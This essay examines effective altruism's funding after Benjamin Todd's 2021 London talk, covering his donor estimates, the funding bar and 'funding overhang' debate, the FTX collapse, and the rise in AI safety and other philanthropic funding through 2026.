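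Karnofsky joined the AI company Anthropic. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, he said people no longer had to be self-starting theorists or policy specialists to work on AI safety, because there was now probably a way to use almost any skill.

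## Deciding how to use the new money

Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in his London talk that effective altruism had become much richer and should become more ambitious. Because Google searches for its name were flat, some people thought the movement had stopped growing. Todd replied that these searches mostly come from people who have just heard of EA (80,000 Hours, *The growth of effective altruism*, transcript). He cared more about how many people were already deeply involved and how much money they had to work with.

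### $46 billion and 2,300 people

Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to EA causes, almost five times as much as in 2015. He warned that the figure could be wrong by a factor of five either way, so the true total might be anything from $9 billion to $230 billion. In the July article behind this part of the talk, 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), he had suggested a much smaller error of about $10 billion, and broken the total down by donor:

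| Donors | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna (Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy) | 22.5 |
| The founders of FTX | 16.5 |
| Other donors to charities recommended by GiveWell | 3.3 |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 |
| Entrepreneurs' pledges through Founders Pledge | 0.8 |
| Pledges through Giving What We Can | 0.5 |
| Other medium-sized donors | 0.5 |
| Total | 46.1 |

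Most of this money was still in shares and cryptocurrency. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Tuna had said they wanted to give away everything within their lifetimes. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, intended to donate most of his fortune, which had grown by another five or six billion dollars by October. Todd counted the FTX fortune more or less in full, but he discounted smaller donors' promises. He counted only a quarter of what entrepreneurs had promised through Founders Pledge, and assumed that 80% of the money pledged through Giving What We Can would never arrive.

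Todd estimated that committed money grew by 37% a year, which assumes the growth took five years. Over the six years from 2015 to 2021, the same increase is about 29% a year.

Donors were spending far less than they had committed. Todd put the total at about $400 million a year, of which Open Philanthropy gave about 60%. That makes

*$400 million ÷ $46 billion ≈ 0.9% a year*

At a 2020 meeting of EA leaders, the median answer to what share of their money donors should give each year was 3%, or about $1.4 billion. Actual spending was lower, but the comparison exaggerates the gap. Todd had based his spending figure mainly on grants from 2017 to 2019, while much of the fortune dated from the boom of 2020 and 2021. The FTX founders also could not sell many of their shares without crashing the price. Excluding FTX, donors were spending about 1.4% a year, still less than half the leaders' median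 answer.

Todd found people harder to count. About 900 people rated themselves highly engaged in the 2019 EA Survey. He checked how many staff had filled it in at organisations whose size he knew, and estimated that 40% of highly engaged people had responded, for a total of about 2,300. The same method gave growth of 13% in 2020, while his other methods gave 0% to 30%. He also guessed that 3% of the group left each year and that, with a constant number of newcomers, it would level off at around 10,000, which implies about 300 newcomers a year.

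### Where the money and the people went

The money and the most engaged people were working on quite different problems, as 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) had set out in August:

| Cause | Share of funding, 2019 | Share of the most engaged people, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 44% | 6% |
| Farm animal welfare | 13% | 10% |
| AI | 10% | 18% |
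| Biosecurity | 10% | 4% |
| Movement building, rationality and research on priorities | 6% | 37% |

Todd thought this was partly as it should be. Global health charities can hire plenty of good people who have never heard of effective altruism, so donors can spend a lot there quickly. AI alignment had no established field to hire from, and building a movement requires staff who believe in it. People who cared about EA's ideas were therefore most useful in areas like these, where it was hardest to hire outsiders.

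He was less happy with the overall balance. He valued a year of a person's work at $100,000, added that to the funding, and compared the result with what EA leaders had called ideal in a 2020 survey. Global poverty had 30% of the combined resources, against an ideal of 9%, while AI had 13%, against an ideal of 28%. The gap was proportionally largest for "broad longtermism", which includes preventing wars between great powers and improving how institutions make decisions. Leaders wanted it to have roughly 5–15%, and Todd thought it had less than 1%. He hoped the other causes would grow faster than global health, which he did not want to cut.

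These shares depend heavily on the $100,000 figure, which Todd had warned could be off by a factor of ten. At $1 million a year, global poverty's share falls from 30% to about 11%, close to the ideal, while AI's rises only to 17%. Todd said later in the talk that he would often prefer a good person in one of the key jobs to millions of dollars a year in donations. If even a modest share of the movement's people were worth that much, global health was not clearly getting too much, though AI was still getting too little. Staff of longtermist organisations were also heavily represented among the survey's respondents, so the survey was not neutral.

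### Spend now, or wait for something better

Todd saw two ways to use $46 billion. One was to immediately fund the best projects that could absorb billions. In global development, that might mean GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people. For longtermists, it might mean green energy research, which already received $35 billion a year, or, perhaps better, a large expansion of existing pandemic prevention measures.

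Donors had chosen the other option, which was to hold out for projects that did more good per dollar. The funding bar is the cost-effectiveness a project must be expected to reach before donors will fund it. In global health, Todd put the bar at around the level of the Against Malaria Foundation, which GiveWell, a charity evaluator, considered 15 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly. In longtermism, he could only describe it loosely. A project with a reasonable chance of doing something useful about AI safety or engineered pandemics might get money, and donors hoped such projects would be at least ten times as good as green energy research. A new charity might have to aim ten times higher still, since early estimates are usually too optimistic.

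Todd's figure for global health was probably too high. In *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'*, Todd (2022) estimated that the least cost-effective charity GiveWell was funding was about 10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers around 2015, 7 times in 2021 and 8 times in 2022. So in 2021, a charity half as cost-effective as the one he had named in London could still get funding.

The argument for waiting depends on whether better projects will turn up. After the talk, someone asked Todd whether donors should lower their bar for funding. He said he wasn't a funder and had no strong view, but thought the main consideration was how quickly donors expected to find projects above the bar. Spending ten years on research and hiring, while investments perhaps doubled the money, seemed reasonable to him unless the present was an unusually important time, which he said it might well be. He also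 said that spending 1% a year seemed too low.

Two commenters objected to talking about a single bar. They argued that a new charity may be worth funding even if it will probably fall short, because funders learn how good it is. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a charity has a 10% chance of being five times as good as the bar and is otherwise useless. On average it is half as good as the bar, so a trial grant of $100,000 wastes the equivalent of $50,000. But if the trial succeeds and the charity can use another $10 million, that money does as much good as $50 million spent at the bar. A 10% chance of that $40 million gain is worth $4 million, far more than the trial wastes. The commenters also pointed out that a charity only slightly above the bar may be valuable if it can grow very large.

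Todd accepted this and suggested that funders ask how likely a project is to clear the bar, by how much, and how far it could expand. The bar is then still useful as a description of where donors want most of their money to end up, but they can reasonably make small grants below it.

### "Funding overhang"

In July Todd had described the situation as a funding overhang, meaning that donors had more money than good projects could use. He illustrated it with what he called "semi-made-up numbers". He supposed that EA donors would employ 30% of the movement's active members at $100,000 each, and could spend 2% of their capital a year forever:

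| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Active members | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Sustainable income per year | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| Cost of employing 30% of members | $75 million | $225 million |
| Overhang per year | $125 million | $775 million |

The calculation includes only the salaries of effective altruists. Donors can also buy malaria nets or pay academics, as Todd acknowledged, so an overhang did not mean that the money had no use.

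Many people still heard it that way. *Despite billions of extra funding* describes people who were no longer sure that their small donations did any good. Others concluded that grants must be easy to get. In London, Todd said he had caused similar confusion earlier by calling the movement "talent constrained", which led people to think it would be easy to find a job. In 2022 he proposed dropping "overhang" and saying only that the bar had gone up or down, because more money is always useful, but less so as the amount grows.

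Vaidehi Agarwalla replied that this was part of a pattern in which 80,000 Hours published a catchy idea for a mass audience and later told everyone they had taken it too far, often without acknowledging its own part in the problem. Her examples were earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income), management consulting, talent gaps and now the overhang. Todd partly agreed, and called earning to give the most damaging case. He doubted that anyone had taken the wrong job because of "funding overhang", and asked whether she would prefer him to publish half as often and check more beforehand.

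Owen Cotton-Barratt thought the term was worth keeping. In parts of longtermism where money was hardly a constraint, he considered the value of spending another dollar now close to zero, while the value of having another dollar was well above zero because donors could save it for later. "The bar" doesn't express this difference very well. But most listeners take the older term to mean that money is worthless, so it needs an explanation every time, and Todd was probably right to give it up.

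### Jobs and megaprojects

If money was plentiful, people who could turn it into good projects became more valuable. Todd named grantmakers, researchers who could think of new ways to spend, founders, managers, and people who would recruit for these roles. He would often choose one such person over millions of dollars in donations a year, and occasionally over more than $10 million. He urged people who were earning to give to apply for these jobs, although he still thought earning to give and donating to GiveDirectly might do more good than 98% of jobs. He also said work in government or journalism could be just as valuable and did not need EA money.

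The numbers were less encouraging for people starting a career. In July Todd had counted about 40 supporting jobs advertised in two months, or perhaps 240 a year, and guessed that about 1,000 early-career people in the movement were looking for them. His slogan in London was "Find ways to limit your downsides and then aim high," and he advised people to have a backup plan.

To Todd, aiming high as a movement meant starting megaprojects, which could each spend $100 million a year. Many EA organisations, including his own, would have struggled to spend more than $10 million a year well. Raising spending from $400 million a year to $1 billion would take six megaprojects or sixty ordinary projects. Todd didn't know what the megaprojects should be, but he mentioned a worldwide system for detecting new pathogens, a school or university inspired by EA, and taking over from the MacArthur Foundation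 as the biggest funder of nuclear security.

It was not obvious who would run the megaprojects. In the comments on *Is effective altruism growing?*, one entrepreneur complained that the movement put off people like him by treating EA as an intellectual exercise. Another commenter, who had co-founded several companies, thought entrepreneurs were partly responsible, because they were often overconfident and rarely willing to spend a few years learning the field in a junior role. Todd recalled that a project to train longtermist founders had closed, partly because it could not find enough candidates. He wanted more new organisations like Redwood Research, but it had ten staff and was much smaller than a megaproject.

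### One billionaire in a thousand

Todd used Bankman-Fried as an example to argue for ambition. MacAskill had met him in 2012 while speaking to MIT students about earning to give, and Bankman-Fried had gone on to do it. Perhaps 1,000 people were highly engaged in EA in 2015, and one of them had since become the richest person under 30 in the world, which Todd called "pretty good odds".

Todd's estimate of the odds is much weaker than it sounds. Even if someone had chosen the 1,000 people in advance and waited to see how many became billionaires, a single success would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180 (a 95% confidence interval). But Todd did the calculation because Bankman-Fried had succeeded. If nobody in EA had made a fortune, he would have had no reason to work out the odds, and if someone in another small movement had made one, that movement could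 have made the same argument. Todd also thought that aiming to become a billionaire had probably been necessary for Bankman-Fried's success. Judging whether it is good advice would require knowing what happened to everyone else who aimed that high, including how many people they hurt.

The money depended just as much on a few people. Moskovitz, Tuna and the FTX founders accounted for 85% of Todd's total. In July, Todd had warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a crash or to a competitor, and had advised EA investors to avoid shares and currencies that would fall along with it. In London he gave a wide margin of error for the total but did not repeat this warning.

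### The boom and the collapse

Some of the money was already helping people in London with travel costs. In early 2022 Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year.

In May 2022, MacAskill called for "judicious ambition" in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*. He remembered CEA's first office, a badly lit basement under an estate agent's where staff earned £15,000 a year and ate the same baguettes and hummus every day. He missed it, but thought saving staff time now mattered more than saving money. He feared that visible luxury would drive away people with strong morals, that people would come to believe whatever got them grants, and that weak projects would continue. Even so, he thought the movement was more likely to fail by doing too little. The Future Fund had rejected over 95% of applications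 in its open call, so grants were still hard to get.

MacAskill was also an adviser to the Future Fund, as Rob Wiblin told listeners to the 80,000 Hours podcast that year, so he was not a neutral observer. He acknowledged that funding could fall a lot, "especially if FTX crashes". But he wanted the movement to prepare particularly for having more money, because it could achieve more in that case. This makes sense for plans that are easy to reverse, but less sense for someone who gives up a job or hires staff because a donor has promised a grant.

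Money was already getting tighter. By mid-2022, GiveWell had gone from having more money than it could spend well to expecting too little to fund all the good opportunities it found (GiveWell 2022). A commenter under Todd's post noted that Open Philanthropy's assets had fallen by about 40%.

FTX collapsed in November 2022. The Future Fund's leaders resigned, writing in an open letter that they could no longer process grants and doubted the "legitimacy and integrity" of the business funding them (quoted in Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development*). US prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried with fraud, and a jury convicted him a year later. His foundation had given out about $160 million by September 2022, less than 1% of the $24 billion he was supposedly worth earlier that year.

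Without FTX, Todd's own table leaves

*$46.1 billion − $16.5 billion = $29.6 billion*

If Moskovitz and Tuna's share also fell by 40%, about $21 billion remained. That is still twice the total for 2015, but it weakens the claim that money had grown faster than the number of people. Without FTX, funding roughly tripled between 2015 and 2021, and so did the number of people in Todd's illustration of the overhang. The overhang would have been about $370 million a year instead of $775 million. So there was still more money for each good project than in 2015, but most of the change Todd described in London came from FTX.

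80,000 Hours kept its 2021 articles online for transparency, according to its *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022). The following May, 80,000 Hours (2023) explained how it had changed its advice. It now used Bankman-Fried as a negative example, was more sceptical of very ambitious earning to give, checked its case studies more carefully, and talked less about maximising. It also removed founding a new project from its list of priority careers, partly because there was less money and partly because so many people had already started one. In London, the advice on limiting downsides had mainly been to have a backup plan. The new advice was to limit downsides "for both yourself and the world" before looking for upsides.

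### Funding in 2025 and 2026

Todd expected Open Philanthropy to be giving about $1 billion a year fairly soon, and forecasters on the website Metaculus expected it to reach that level by 2030. It did so in 2025, under its new name, Coefficient Giving. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) reports that about half of that year's money went to reducing global catastrophic risks and about 35% to global health. Coefficient Giving has also set aside $175 million in 2026 for programmes that GiveWell recommends.

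Funding for AI safety has grown fastest. By Todd's figures, it received $40 million from all EA donors in 2019. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and a forecast of over $1 billion for 2026, with $352 million committed in August alone. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists other large funders, including Longview Philanthropy, which may direct $350 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation, which may give $250 million. Its estimates for 2026 total about $1.8 billion, with some double counting. That is more than four times what EA donors were spending on all causes when Todd spoke.

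Some of the grants are now close to the size he had in mind. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers whom the doctoral student had met in London. Redwood is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Todd was also right about grantmakers, since Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main thing holding it back. It has responded by making decisions faster, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In one case it approved $10 million within 12 days of the first conversation. Moving this quickly may be sensible if AI is advancing as fast as Coefficient Giving thinks, but it also leaves fewer people to notice a mistake.

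The next fortune may come from Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). An estimate a month earlier was nearly $80 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The pledge is voluntary and the founders can revoke it (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). They also may not give all the money to causes that effective altruists favour. In 2021, Todd counted Founders Pledge at a quarter of its face value, which would put the $112 billion pledge at $28 billion. By the method he used for FTX, it would be more than twice his total for the whole movement.
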